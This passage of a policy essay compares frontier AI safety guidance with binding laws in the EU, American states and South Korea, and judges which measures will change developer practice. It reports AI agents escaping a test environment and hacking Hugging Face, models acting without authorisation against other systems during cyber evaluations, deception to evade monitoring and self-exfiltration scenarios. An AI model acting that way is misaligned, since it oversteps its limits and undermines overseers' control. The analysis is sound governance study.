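He considers a text with none of these features almost certainly a substitute for law, and he puts the Bletchley, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi summit declarations in that group. The OECD's AI Principles are a partial exception, because its members review one another's progress and the EU drew on the principles when it wrote its AI law.

Floridi's test gives a less discouraging result for the texts aimed at developers. The Seoul commitments named the companies, gave them a deadline and required a public document, so they have the third of his four signs and part of the fourth. The Hiroshima framework asks for annual reports, and the OECD has already revised it once. Neither has a timetable for a binding agreement. Floridi says that even all four signs do not guarantee success, and he does not explain how to classify a text that has two of them.

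His claim that each declaration weakens the next is also difficult to test. The research he cites on ignored warnings concerns hazards such as tornadoes, and he offers no measure of how governments or companies responded to successive AI summits. Growing participation in the Hiroshima process does not refute him, since he expects companies to take part in anything that requires little of them. There were fewer leading developers in Paris than in Seoul, but the absence of the American government could explain that as well as his claim does.

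Floridi says he would be proved wrong by evidence that successive declarations made binding agreements more likely. The EU and California have since written safety frameworks into their own rules, but neither set of rules is an international agreement, and lawmakers may have had reasons other than the declarations. SaferAI's work partly answers his point about wasted effort, since the group both signed the Paris declaration and graded the Seoul frameworks. Its researchers could show how little most companies had promised only because the Seoul commitments had led those companies to put their promises in writing.

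## Have national frontier AI rules converged, and did guidance cause it?

The EU, three American states and South Korea have passed binding rules for developers of frontier AI. Most of these rules require a document much like the safety frameworks that companies promised in Seoul. The guidance came before the laws, which suggests that it led to them, but lawmakers may have copied one another or written into law what leading companies were already doing.

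### What the rules require

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, found four measures in every text it examined: a written safety framework, publication of that framework, an assessment of a model's risks, and steps to reduce them. Most of the texts also require companies to report incidents.

| | Legal force | Written framework and publication | Risk assessment | Incident reports |
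|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Binding Act, with a voluntary Code as one way to comply | Full text to the regulator, public summary where needed | Before release | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Published | Before release, with a public summary | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is at risk |
| New York, RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Published | Before release | 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is at risk |
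| Illinois, SB 315 | From January 2027 | Published | Before release, with yearly independent audits from 2028 | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is at risk |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | In force since January 2026 | Results go to a ministry | Throughout the model's life | Developers must monitor and handle incidents |
| US executive order, June 2026 | Voluntary | None | Government access for up to 30 days before release | None |

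The EU's AI Act sets broad duties for developers of the most capable models. They must evaluate the models, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattack. The voluntary Code of Practice adds the written framework and most of the detail. A company that does not sign the code must show by other means that it complies with the Act.

China relies more on standards. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026) describes a framework from the standards committee TC260 with a special tier for advanced systems. Chinese companies must also register chatbots before offering them to the public, but registration deals mainly with content. Under Japan's 2025 AI law, companies are expected to cooperate with government guidance but face no penalties if they don't. Britain's AI Security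 Institute tests frontier models by agreement with their developers.

The US federal government has opposed state AI laws, and in December 2025 the president ordered a task force to challenge them in court. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which had reportedly found thousands of software flaws by itself. In June the president signed an order for a voluntary scheme in which developers let the government examine models before release. The order explicitly rejects licensing. Yet in the same month the government used export controls to temporarily stop non-US citizens from using Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable.

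### Shared words, different reach

The EU and the American states define frontier AI differently, though both do so partly by the number of arithmetic operations used in training. The EU's strictest duties start at 10²⁵ operations, and its AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces them, can extend them to smaller models. California and New York start at 10²⁶ and require a framework only from developers with annual revenue above $500 million. According to GCSP, South Korea and China also use a figure near 10²⁶.

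Using estimates from the research group Epoch AI, CSIS counted three models above 10²⁶ operations in May 2026 and about fifteen between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. The EU's strictest rules, which start at 10²⁵, would therefore cover about 18 models, while the state rules, which start at 10²⁶, would cover three.

These counts are uncertain because they rest on outside estimates of how companies trained their models. The three largest models also may not be the most dangerous. In 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter bill, and warned that smaller, specialised models could be at least as dangerous as the large ones it covered. CSIS adds that more efficient training might give smaller models frontier abilities. A state that relies on training size alone could therefore miss dangerous smaller models.

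The rules also differ on what counts as an incident. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a supposedly isolated environment and hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face. The EU counts a serious cybersecurity breach as a serious incident, and companies that have signed the Code must report one within five days. California's definition mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophe, defined as more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or more than $1 billion in damage. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round monitoring, but only if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A hack that injures nobody could therefore be reportable in the EU but not in California.

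The deadlines run from the moment a developer discovers the incident, so a short deadline helps little if the developer monitors its models badly. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* from the California Attorney General's Office alleges that the attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later. If one developer takes 14 days to notice an incident and then uses all 72 hours that New York allows, its report arrives on day 17. If another notices after one day and uses all 15 days that California allows, its report arrives on day 16.

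Penalties differ even more than deadlines. The EU can fine a developer €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, and New York up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. South Korea's maximum is 30 million won, or about $20,000, and its government has promised not to impose fines in the law's first year.

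### What the convergence studies count

The nine texts that CSIS chose to compare were likely to be similar. Six are bills from American states, and the others are the EU Code, the Seoul commitments and a proposal that Anthropic wrote for legislators. Three of the six bills have become law, two were still before state legislatures, and California's governor had vetoed the sixth. Of the state laws, only SB 53 was in force when the analysis ended in June 2026.

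The state bills are also poor evidence of worldwide agreement because their sponsors worked together. Counting them separately exaggerates convergence, just as counting EU countries separately did for Basel III. CSIS acknowledges that similar texts do not guarantee similar conduct. It cites a Project Midas tracker that graded Anthropic a B− on how well it kept its Seoul commitments and the other leading developers a C or worse.

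American bills did become more alike over time, but largely by dropping their strictest provisions. SB 1047, the vetoed Californian bill, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, a requirement that none of the later bills includes. An early version of the RAISE Act prohibited developers from releasing models that posed too great a risk, but legislators removed the ban. Companies had promised in Seoul to withhold such models, so removing the ban made the states' rules more alike while moving them further from the guidance.

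*The Essential Convergence* (2026), a study by the Indian think tank Strategic Foresight Group, makes a broader claim. According to ICT4Peace's summary, *New Report Finds Emerging AI Safety Convergence*, countries including the United States, China, India, Brazil and South Africa are adopting complementary approaches to four extreme risks: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and loss of human control. The study proposes a global compact built on safeguards such as testing before release and incident reporting.

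Governments may well worry about the same four dangers, but that doesn't mean they have adopted the same rules. The GCSP article, which promotes the study, uses the company G42's safety policy as evidence for the United Arab Emirates and Shanghai AI Lab's as evidence for China. It also says that Brazil and South Korea have passed laws, whereas the study's own summary describes both countries as still developing them, although South Korea's law was already in force. A survey that combines laws, drafts and company policies can show that an idea is popular, but not how many governments have acted on it. Neither this study nor CSIS's measures enforcement.

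*Bridging frameworks* (Ségerie and Salter, 2026) describes how the French group CeSIA compared the Hiroshima reporting questionnaire with the EU's rules. CeSIA found that 80 per cent of the questions concerned something the EU rules cover, and that 58 per cent of those showed strong or partial alignment. That amounts to 46 per cent of all the questions, so the overlap is smaller than it may first sound. Still, a company that has to answer both can reuse much of the same evidence.

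The OECD.AI Index assesses how far countries have implemented the OECD's Recommendation on AI, which contains its AI Principles. If the OECD repeats the assessment with the same method, the results can show whether countries are getting closer to the guidance, which a list of signatories cannot. But the Recommendation covers ten subjects, including research funding, skills and international cooperation, and only one of them is the security and safety of AI systems. If all ten counted equally, a country that went from no safety policy to a perfect one would gain 10 points out of 100, and it could gain as many by training more engineers. The overall score is therefore weak evidence about frontier AI.

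### Where the safety framework came from

The written framework is the element that most resembles international guidance, but both the practice and the idea of requiring it by law predate the Seoul commitments of May 2024. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023. In February 2024, the California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which would have required developers to write a "safety and security protocol".

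The EU Act, which became law later that year, did not mention a safety framework for these models, but it required the AI Office to take "international approaches" into account when organising the drafting of the Code. The experts who wrote the Code therefore had an official reason to look at the Seoul commitments, although this does not show that the Code would have been different without them.

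Three of the key texts appeared within four days in July 2025. Anthropic published its proposal for legislators on 7 July, Wiener announced on 9 July that SB 53 would require large developers to disclose their safety policies, and the Commission released the final Code on 10 July. The disclosure requirement in SB 53 therefore could not have been copied from the final Code, although drafts of the Code had been public since November 2024.

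Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* credits a domestic source, a group of experts whom the governor had asked for advice after vetoing SB 1047. The law firm O'Melveny's *California Enacts First-of-its-Kind AI Safety Regulation* (2025) also traces the Act to that group's report.

The best evidence that Seoul mattered is in the findings at the start of SB 53, where the legislature noted that major developers had voluntarily made safety frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough. The Seoul deadline had prompted several companies to publish frameworks, so the practice the legislature cited was partly a product of the guidance. But the legislature might have reached the same conclusion from the three leading developers that already had frameworks.

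The EU and all three states require developers to report incidents to the authorities, but this requirement did not come from the Seoul commitments, which contain no such promise. SB 1047 would have given developers 72 hours to report an incident, and CSIS notes that rules on data breaches and on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure sometimes set the same limit. Legislators probably borrowed the limit from those rules.

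Whistleblower protection also spread, although the Seoul commitments did not include it. It appears in every other text that CSIS compared except the final RAISE Act. If the commitments had been the main source of the laws, the laws should have kept their promise to withhold dangerous models, and measures missing from the commitments should have been rarer. South Korea's AI law is also hard to reconcile with their influence. The country co-hosted the summit and passed the law seven months later, but did not require frontier developers to publish a framework.

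### Other explanations for the similarity

Companies' existing practice explains much of what the laws contain, and much of what was left out is due to their lobbying. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that legislators weakened SB 53 after pressure from the technology industry. In July 2025 they added a duty to hire outside evaluators, but they removed it before the bill passed. The same duty was dropped from the RAISE Act but survived in Illinois. Most of what remains adds little burden for the leading developers because they were already doing it.

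California's influence on New York is easier to document than Seoul's influence on either. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, three months before California enacted SB 53. When the governor signed the act that December, she and the legislature agreed to changes that brought it closer to California's law. They adopted the $500 million revenue threshold, lowered the number of deaths that defines a catastrophe from 100 to 50, and added loss of control to the list of risks. CSIS suggests that SB 53 had set a benchmark that others could adopt with little controversy. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) likewise say that SB 53 inspired the frameworks in New York and Illinois.

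The training threshold can be traced to another American text, President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which used 10²⁶ operations as the threshold for models that developers had to report to the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but state laws still use the number. A domestic rule spread from a dominant country, as the pressure view would predict, although no state faced a penalty for choosing a different number.

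Accidents cannot explain the early laws, because the EU Code, SB 53 and the RAISE Act were complete before Anthropic restricted Mythos in April 2026 and before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. These events do help explain the federal order and the recent enforcement.

Legislators may also have written similar rules because they faced the same problem. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier*, a comparison of the three state laws, supports mandatory transparency because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. Legislators could reason the same way without having heard of the Seoul commitments.

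Finally, the same experts advised several governments. Yoshua Bengio, who leads the *International AI Safety Report*, supported SB 1047 and then chaired a working group on the EU Code. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford helped write both the Code and the report behind SB 53. Stephen Clare worked on the *International AI Safety Report* and on Carnegie's advice about implementing SB 53. Michael Chen, a co-author of the Carnegie advice, has since joined the California agency that receives incident reports. As with food hazard plans, this overlap makes it hard to say which text influenced which.

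CSIS calls this process "coevolution" and doubts that the EU exported its rules to the United States. Coevolution fits the dates and the overlapping names, but it is compatible with almost any amount of influence from guidance. Even if everyone influenced everyone else, we can't infer from that how much any one text contributed.

### What would show that guidance mattered

A similar requirement is weak evidence if lawmakers would probably have adopted it anyway. The strength of a piece of evidence E can be written as a ratio:

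R = P(E if guidance played a part) ÷ P(E if it did not).

Suppose a legislature that draws on guidance has a 90 per cent chance of requiring a safety framework, and one that ignores guidance has a 75 per cent chance because companies already write them. The ratio is 1.2, so someone who began with even odds that guidance had played a part should raise the probability only from 50 to about 55 per cent. An unusual detail found only in the guidance is much stronger evidence. If a legislature that draws on guidance had a 30 per cent chance of including that detail, and one that ignores it had a 2 per cent chance, the ratio would be 15 and the probability would rise to about 94 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they show why the 10²⁶ threshold is better evidence of where the state laws came from than the general idea of a framework is.

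The Seoul commitments contain few such details because they leave thresholds and methods to the companies. Drafts that changed soon after an international text appeared could provide better evidence, especially if officials gave that text as the reason. A country with no leading developers, little trade at stake and none of the shared advisers would also be a good test, as would a revision of the guidance that led several governments to amend existing rules. No official statement about SB 53 or the Code provides such evidence of Seoul's influence. Guidance probably helped make it normal for developers to have a safety framework, while domestic politics and company practice decided what the law required.

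### Enforcement so far

The Commission gained the power to enforce the EU's rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. The AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a company to correct problems and impose fines (高, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, 2026). Three weeks later, it sent developers its first formal requests for information (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Developers of the most capable models received extra questions about severe risks. There were more than 30 recipients, and some of the questions concerned copyright, according to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026).

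In September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that the Act was "not just a set of rules on paper anymore" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission later asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, where these had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also describes an open letter from campaigners, politicians and researchers urging the EU to follow these questions with evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary.

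The EU has therefore reached the third step of adoption, enforcement, but only its early stages. It is preparing for long investigations. Draft rules from October would give the Commission five years to impose a fine, and any of six investigative measures would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*).

The AI Office still depends heavily on what companies tell it. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company's blog post. The open letter argued that the strictest duties depend on developers' own declarations, and called on the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. The AI Office has opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support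 model testing.

National authorities in Europe are further behind. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission which office would be their contact point for supervision. The delay matters less for frontier models, which the AI Office supervises directly, than for high-risk uses of AI.

California has sued OpenAI, largely under older laws. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack in August 2026 and subpoenaed OpenAI for evidence at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026)). He sued on 16 November. California Attorney General's Office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

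The title page of the complaint cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, but not SB 53. Unfair-competition law can cover breaches of other statutes, so the case could still involve SB 53. Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta wants a judge to order changes in OpenAI's practices and make it give up any profits from those he considers dangerous. OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out for a problem every major AI laboratory had identified, and said that it had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports on the attack.

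Bonta also argues that OpenAI's safety promises were deceptive. If the court agrees, a developer could face legal consequences for breaking a published promise, even if no AI law required it. Voluntary guidance would then matter more, because it encourages companies to make such promises. Such a ruling would also give their lawyers a reason to keep the wording vague.

Government institutes can check some claims by testing the models. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI to examine their models' capabilities and national security implications before release. Britain's institute tests whether models can help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons, and how easily users can get around their safeguards. Such tests can reveal dangers that a well-written framework misses, but both institutes rely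 on developers' cooperation and neither can block a release on its own authority.

CSIS observed that no authority could have compelled Anthropic to limit Mythos to selected organisations, as it chose to do in April 2026. The American export controls in June showed that a sufficiently alarmed government could find a way to restrict a model. Since August the EU has had a power designed to restrict models, but so far it has only threatened to use it.

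## Which parts of frontier AI guidance are likely to change practice

International guidance mainly asks frontier developers to publish a safety framework, report incidents, test models for dangerous capabilities before release, protect model weights from theft, and delay the release of any model that fails a test. Experience in banking, food and tax suggests that developers will adopt some of these much more fully than others. In those fields, guidance changed conduct most where outsiders could check it easily, where doing the same as others saved money, or where refusal brought a penalty. Compliance on paper only was most common where real compliance was expensive and hard to check.

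The table sorts the five by cost and ease of checking, as for bank supervision in East Asia.

| | Complying costs little | Complying costs a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Outsiders can check cheaply** | Publishing a safety framework; reporting an incident that outsiders have noticed | Delaying a model after a published test failure |
| **Outsiders can check only at high cost** | Testing before release | Reporting an incident that only the developer knows about; protecting model weights; delaying a model after a private test failure |

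Incident reporting and delay appear twice because the difficulty of checking them depends on what outsiders already know.

### Publishing a safety framework

Writing a safety framework takes some staff time and costs the developer's home government almost nothing, and anyone can see whether the document exists. Developers also benefit from a common template because they can use one framework as the basis for complying with laws in the EU, California, New York and Illinois. The Seoul commitments carried no penalty, but a large developer that ignores those laws risks a fine.

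By the end of 2027, nearly every developer that these laws cover will probably have a framework, more because of the laws than the guidance. The contents will improve more slowly. Readers can easily check whether a framework has a section on halting development, but not whether the company would halt, so frameworks will come to share the same sections before they make similar commitments. The effect of guidance alone will be clearest in companies that no law requires to publish a framework. Six Seoul signatories still had no published framework at the last count, which suggests that the effect is limited.

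### Reporting incidents

Filling in a report takes little effort, but a developer that reports a near miss may lose customers or give a prosecutor evidence, and its government may not want to embarrass a leading national company. If an outsider has already noticed the incident, as Hugging Face did in July 2026, reporting it does little further harm.

Penalties vary so much that the same developer could have opposite incentives in different places. Suppose reporting a hidden incident would cost it 5 million, in dollars or euros, in lost contracts and legal fees. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, so on fines alone, hiding one incident would cost less than reporting it even if discovery were certain. The EU could fine a company with a turnover of €20 billion up to €600 million, so reporting would be cheaper if the chance of discovery were above about 0.8 per cent (5/600).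 Real fines are usually below the maximum, and a cover-up also damages a company's reputation, but the gap between the two systems is very large.

Coordination has clear benefits here, since a company would rather classify an incident once than differently for each regulator. In the Paris declaration, as published by the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the signatories recognised the value of aligning their classifications and sharing "material precursor signals of serious harm", which would include near misses. Governments also promised confidential channels for whistleblowers, which matter because an employee may be the only person outside management who knows about an incident.

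Common forms and definitions for incident reporting will probably spread within a few years. Developers will report what others could discover anyway, but will under-report near misses inside their own laboratories. The share of reports about incidents that no outsider had noticed would be a better test of this prediction than the total number of reports, which could rise either because safety got worse or because reporting improved.

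### Testing before release

Tests cost much less than training a frontier model, though they can delay a release. A host state that wants to repeat them needs skilled staff. Developers would benefit much more if regulators accepted one another's results. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) describes such an arrangement for electrical goods, in which testing bodies review one another and countries may not repeat tests that another member has done.

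Outsiders can easily learn that a company ran a test, but not how much effort it put into it. Some tests need only the access an ordinary user has, while others require access to the model's internal workings. Even honest results have limits. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* (Tiedrich, 2026) notes that test scores can be inflated and that test conditions can differ from real use. Testing has also become a source of danger. *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’* (Martin, 2026) reports that models took unauthorised action against other organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute.

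The leading developers will keep testing nearly all their major models, as they did before most of the guidance existed. Guidance is more likely to change how they present the results and to prompt testing by smaller companies that need a ready-made method. It will make tests more thorough mainly where a government institute runs its own tests and can compare its findings with the developer's. American officials used salmonella sampling in a similar way to identify meat plants with ineffective safety plans.

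### Protecting model weights

Trager and colleagues warned in 2023 that determined states, and potentially others, could steal AI systems. Running a model takes far less computing power than creating one, so a theft could give a dangerous model to many groups that could never have built it.

Protecting model weights from a foreign intelligence service limits which staff can use them and slows their work. Outsiders can't easily check this protection, and a developer that published the details would help thieves. A common standard would help somewhat, since thieves can otherwise choose the least protected of several similar models. Even without guidance, developers have a strong reason to protect their weights, because the main consequence of neglecting security is the theft itself.

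That reason is still too weak, because the developer bears only part of the loss. In a hypothetical example, a theft would cost the developer $1 billion and everyone else $10 billion, and a $50 million security measure would make a theft 2 percentage points less likely. The measure would save the developer $20 million on average, which is less than it costs, so the developer declines it. Counting everyone's losses, it would save $220 million on average, well above its cost.

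Developers will therefore defend their weights against criminals and competitors whatever international bodies recommend. They will pay for protection against hostile states mainly when a government shares the expense or makes security a condition of a contract. Guidance on theft is irrelevant to models whose developers publish the weights. The Paris signatories acknowledged the danger that such models face abliteration, a technique that removes a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, but promised no specific action against it.

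### Delaying a model that fails a test

A developer that delays a release for a long time can lose revenue and its lead over competitors, and its government may fear that another country will get ahead. Outsiders can see when a model comes out, but they usually don't know what the tests showed or when the company had planned to release it. If an independent tester published a failure, anyone could see whether the company released the model anyway. A rule requiring delay after a failed test would then be expensive to follow but easy to check, and the evidence on banks includes no rule that is both.

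Delay is also a prisoner's dilemma, since each developer gains by releasing while the others wait. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, points out that Anthropic allowed for lower safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold without them. Such clauses are likely to come into use often. If a company has 11 rivals, and each independently has a 10 per cent chance of releasing a dangerous model without safeguards, the chance that at least one does so is

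1 − 0.9¹¹ ≈ 0.69.

The Paris declaration commits its signatories to less than the Seoul commitments did. They promised to build mechanisms that can shut down their models, including during training and internal use, but did not specify which test results would oblige them to take the harder step of using them.

Developers will probably often delay a release by days or weeks to add safeguards, and will sometimes limit who can use a model, as Anthropic did with Mythos. They will rarely withhold a finished model for many months while a competitor sells a similar one, unless a government orders them to. This prediction would be wrong if several companies announced that their models had failed tests and withheld them while rivals released theirs.

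### How AI differs from the older cases

Frontier AI involves few companies in few countries. Among the fifteen countries with the most private investment in AI in 2022, the United States received 54 per cent of the money and China 15 per cent, according to figures that Trager and colleagues reproduce. This concentration makes checking easier, because a regulator can follow a dozen developers model by model but could not do the same for the thousands of firms that set up shell companies. In June 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind attended the same working session with G7 leaders, according to the G7 Research Group.

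Endorsements are also less informative because frontier development is concentrated, and most governments that sign have no frontier developer to restrain. The Dutch list of signatories to the Paris declaration adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom to those on the Canadian list, for a total of nine states, including four of the G7. But Sierra Leone's signature cannot slow the development of any frontier model, and the United States can change more by itself than all nine states together.

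AI methods also change faster than bank accounts or meat plants. The Basel Committee took from 2010 to 2019 to agree and complete a set of standards, and a list of model tests that took nine years to write would be out of date when it was finished. Rapid change favours guidance that can be revised quickly. It also weakens the coordination view's main prediction, that users stay with a standard once enough others have adopted it, because users may have to switch repeatedly.

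Developers have better reasons for secrecy than most banks did, because details of a dangerous capability could help a criminal and details of a training method could help a competitor. Secrecy makes it easier to adopt guidance in name only, and it hinders international inspection. Trager and colleagues note that some states are believed to have used the International Atomic Energy Agency to learn nuclear secrets, and they expect countries with less advanced AI to be tempted to learn AI secrets in a similar way.

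Rivalry between the United States and China removes the kind of pressure that made Swiss banks disclose account data. When Washington demanded the data, no comparable power offered the banks an alternative. In AI, each of the two governments can see its own restraint as helping the other, which makes long delays less likely and limits what they will tell each other about incidents. But rivalry should improve the protection of model weights, because each government wants to keep its best models from the other.

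Finally, severe harm could occur before a review is finished. The FATF's current round of country reviews will take nearly six years, during which developers will release many generations of models. Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé (2026) write in *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* that policymakers must either act on limited information or wait for conclusive data that may come too late. Bank and food regulators learned much of what they know from crises and outbreaks. Mengesha argues that AI regulators cannot safely learn this way because the harm could be greater and the time to respond shorter.

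Uncertainty about where the danger begins also makes cooperation harder. Mengesha cites experiments, modelled on climate change, in which players can pay into a common fund to avert a disaster. When they don't know how much money is enough, contributions collapse, even among players who want to cooperate. Developers that disagree about which capability is too dangerous may behave similarly. But an accident that causes limited harm could quickly raise the penalty for refusal, as the hamburger outbreak did for American meat plants. All this makes periodic reviews less useful for AI, and near-miss reports and plans agreed in advance more useful.

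### Peer review and a fixed format

Peer reviewers of AI authorities would have few countries to visit, so they could return every year instead of every decade. The FATF's experience suggests they should spend little time on the text of laws. They could ask how many models an authority had tested itself, whether any test had changed a release, and how long it took to learn of the last serious incident. As after the Basel reviews, governments would probably fix the easiest flaws first. Secrecy is a bigger obstacle than in banking, because few governments would let officials from a rival state examine their security tests. Reviews among allies are more realistic, but would leave out China.

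A fixed reporting format needs less trust. Ebner, Jamal and colleagues surveyed and interviewed experts for *Mitigating Catastrophic AI-Risks* and concluded that the most feasible near-term forms of cooperation were incident reporting, shared categories of risk and help with building expertise. None of these requires sharing sensitive technical details, which may also make such agreements shallow. But the Common Reporting Standard showed that a list of required data can matter a great deal when an authority can compare it with other information. For AI, that would mean comparing a company's reported results with tests by a government institute.

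Mengesha would extend the idea to emergencies. A public authority would write scenarios, such as a model copying itself out of a laboratory, and developers, cloud companies and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would trigger action and what they would do. The plans would be dated and in the same format, so the authority could find gaps before a crisis. If a developer planned to ask a cloud company to cut off a model, and the cloud company planned to wait for a court order, both would learn of the conflict in advance. Organizations could still file plans they wouldn't or couldn't follow, but regular drills would expose some of these.

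### Certification tied to market access

Trager and colleagues propose trade restrictions as a much stronger incentive. States would create an International AI Organization to set minimum standards with national regulators and certify countries rather than companies. National regulators would license and inspect their own developers, which would reduce the risk of leaking secrets. Certified countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries specialised chips.

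A country would have to put these bans into its own law to be certified. Normally, each government hopes others will punish a rule-breaker so that it doesn't have to. Under this proposal, punishment would be automatic unless governments acted together to stop it.

There is a precedent in aviation, where the International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well states oversee safety and publishes the results, and American regulators can ban airlines based in countries that fall short. Trager and colleagues also want assessors to judge results as well as laws, as the FATF does, though FATF reviews have not closed the gap between countries' laws and their results.

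The proposal depends heavily on which countries join. Suppose meeting the standards would cost a country's AI companies 10 per cent of their revenue. If certified markets buy 12 per cent of what they sell, joining is worth the cost. If a market that buys 5 per cent then leaves, the remaining 7 per cent no longer justifies the cost, so the country leaves too, which shrinks the certified market for everyone else. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the exit of a key state could set off such a cascade.

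The United States is the most important state for the scheme to include. As a founder, it would give the scheme great leverage, partly because chips are easier to control than software. If it stayed out, members would have to ban products built on American AI and deprive their own businesses of many of the best models. Governments gave up taxing American companies' foreign profits under a similar threat of economic harm, so they would probably exempt American AI too. Trager, Kreps and Harack, in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, suggest starting with just a few major players, which makes agreement easier but doesn't remove this problem.

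UNU, the United Nations' university, favours mutual recognition of core safety standards, with transparency as a requirement for market access. It is easier to check whether a developer published certain information before selling in a country than to judge the quality of its home regulator. A publication requirement would also exclude fewer products, so members would be more likely to enforce it.

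### Procurement and insurance

Governments can also influence companies as customers, without waiting for a treaty. Mengesha suggests that companies with better emergency plans could qualify for government contracts, publicly funded computing power or lighter regulation. This approach is particularly suited to protecting model weights, because a defence ministry can inspect a supplier's security in confidence. It has less influence on companies that sell mainly to consumers, and a ministry that badly wants the best model may waive the conditions.

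Mengesha also proposes bonds or insurance that a company would forfeit if it failed to act when one of its declared triggers was met. If releasing a model early would earn a developer $200 million, and the chance of proving a breach is one in two, the bond has to exceed $400 million to deter the early release. A company that chooses its own triggers could set them so high that no model ever reaches them, so an outside body would need to set them, or at least reject any that are too high. Ordinary insurance would also be hard to price, because insurers have to estimate how likely a loss is and how large, and Régis and colleagues explain that nobody can do this with confidence for many AI risks.

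### The G7 options

In September 2026, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, discussed an international "technology stability board" with G7 counterparts. The board would evaluate models before release, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). Prime Minister Mark Carney compared it to the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 created after the 2008 crisis to watch for financial risks that spread across borders. The comparison is imperfect because the Financial Stability Board monitors the whole financial system and does not approve banks' products. A body that tested individual models would need much more technical staff and much deeper access to companies.

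The high-level group that G7 digital ministers listed as an option in October would be easier to create. 春夏冬 reports that it would link the G7's separate channels, including when a serious frontier AI development quickly affects several policy areas. The group would do little to change what developers do in normal times, but in an emergency it could save finance, cybersecurity and foreign ministries hours of working out who should talk to whom.

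techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026) describes a different kind of incentive, a "trusted partners" scheme that G7 leaders discussed at their June summit. The scheme would give other countries access to advanced American models. If the United States made good security a condition of access, other governments would have a strong reason to provide it. But the scheme would put no new pressure on American developers, which build most of the models in question.

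In 2027, the G7 and G20 are more likely to agree on modest measures, such as a reporting format, than on a board with power over AI releases. The United States will hold the G7 presidency that year, as Dawn's *Digital G7 reaches limited deal on child protection, AI energy impact* (2026) notes, and it did not sign the Paris declaration. Britain wants to take international AI standards to the G20 the same year, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026). The G20 includes China, so agreement there would be harder to reach but worth more.

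### Whether precise guidance ages too fast

Critics of precise guidance argue that it will be out of date by the time governments adopt it, and training thresholds give this argument some support. If better methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability to a third each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years and 3.7 × 10²⁴ in three. It would fall below California's threshold almost at once and below the EU's in the third year, but would be just as dangerous.

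Broad guidance avoids going out of date only by leaving the difficult choices to developers. It is better to include specific rules where they can last for years, such as how quickly to report an incident, how many attempts a test result covers, or who may stop a release. Technical bodies should be able to update the list of dangerous capabilities and the tests for them without a new summit, because these go out of date sooner. Japan and the United States solved a similar problem by agreeing to interpret their tax treaty in light of the latest OECD guidelines.

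Frequent updates have drawbacks too, since each one makes companies change their procedures, and countries that update at different times end up with different practices. Precise guidance can also make a test less informative if developers learn the exact questions in advance and train their models to pass. Testers should therefore publish the format and scoring rules but keep many of the questions secret.

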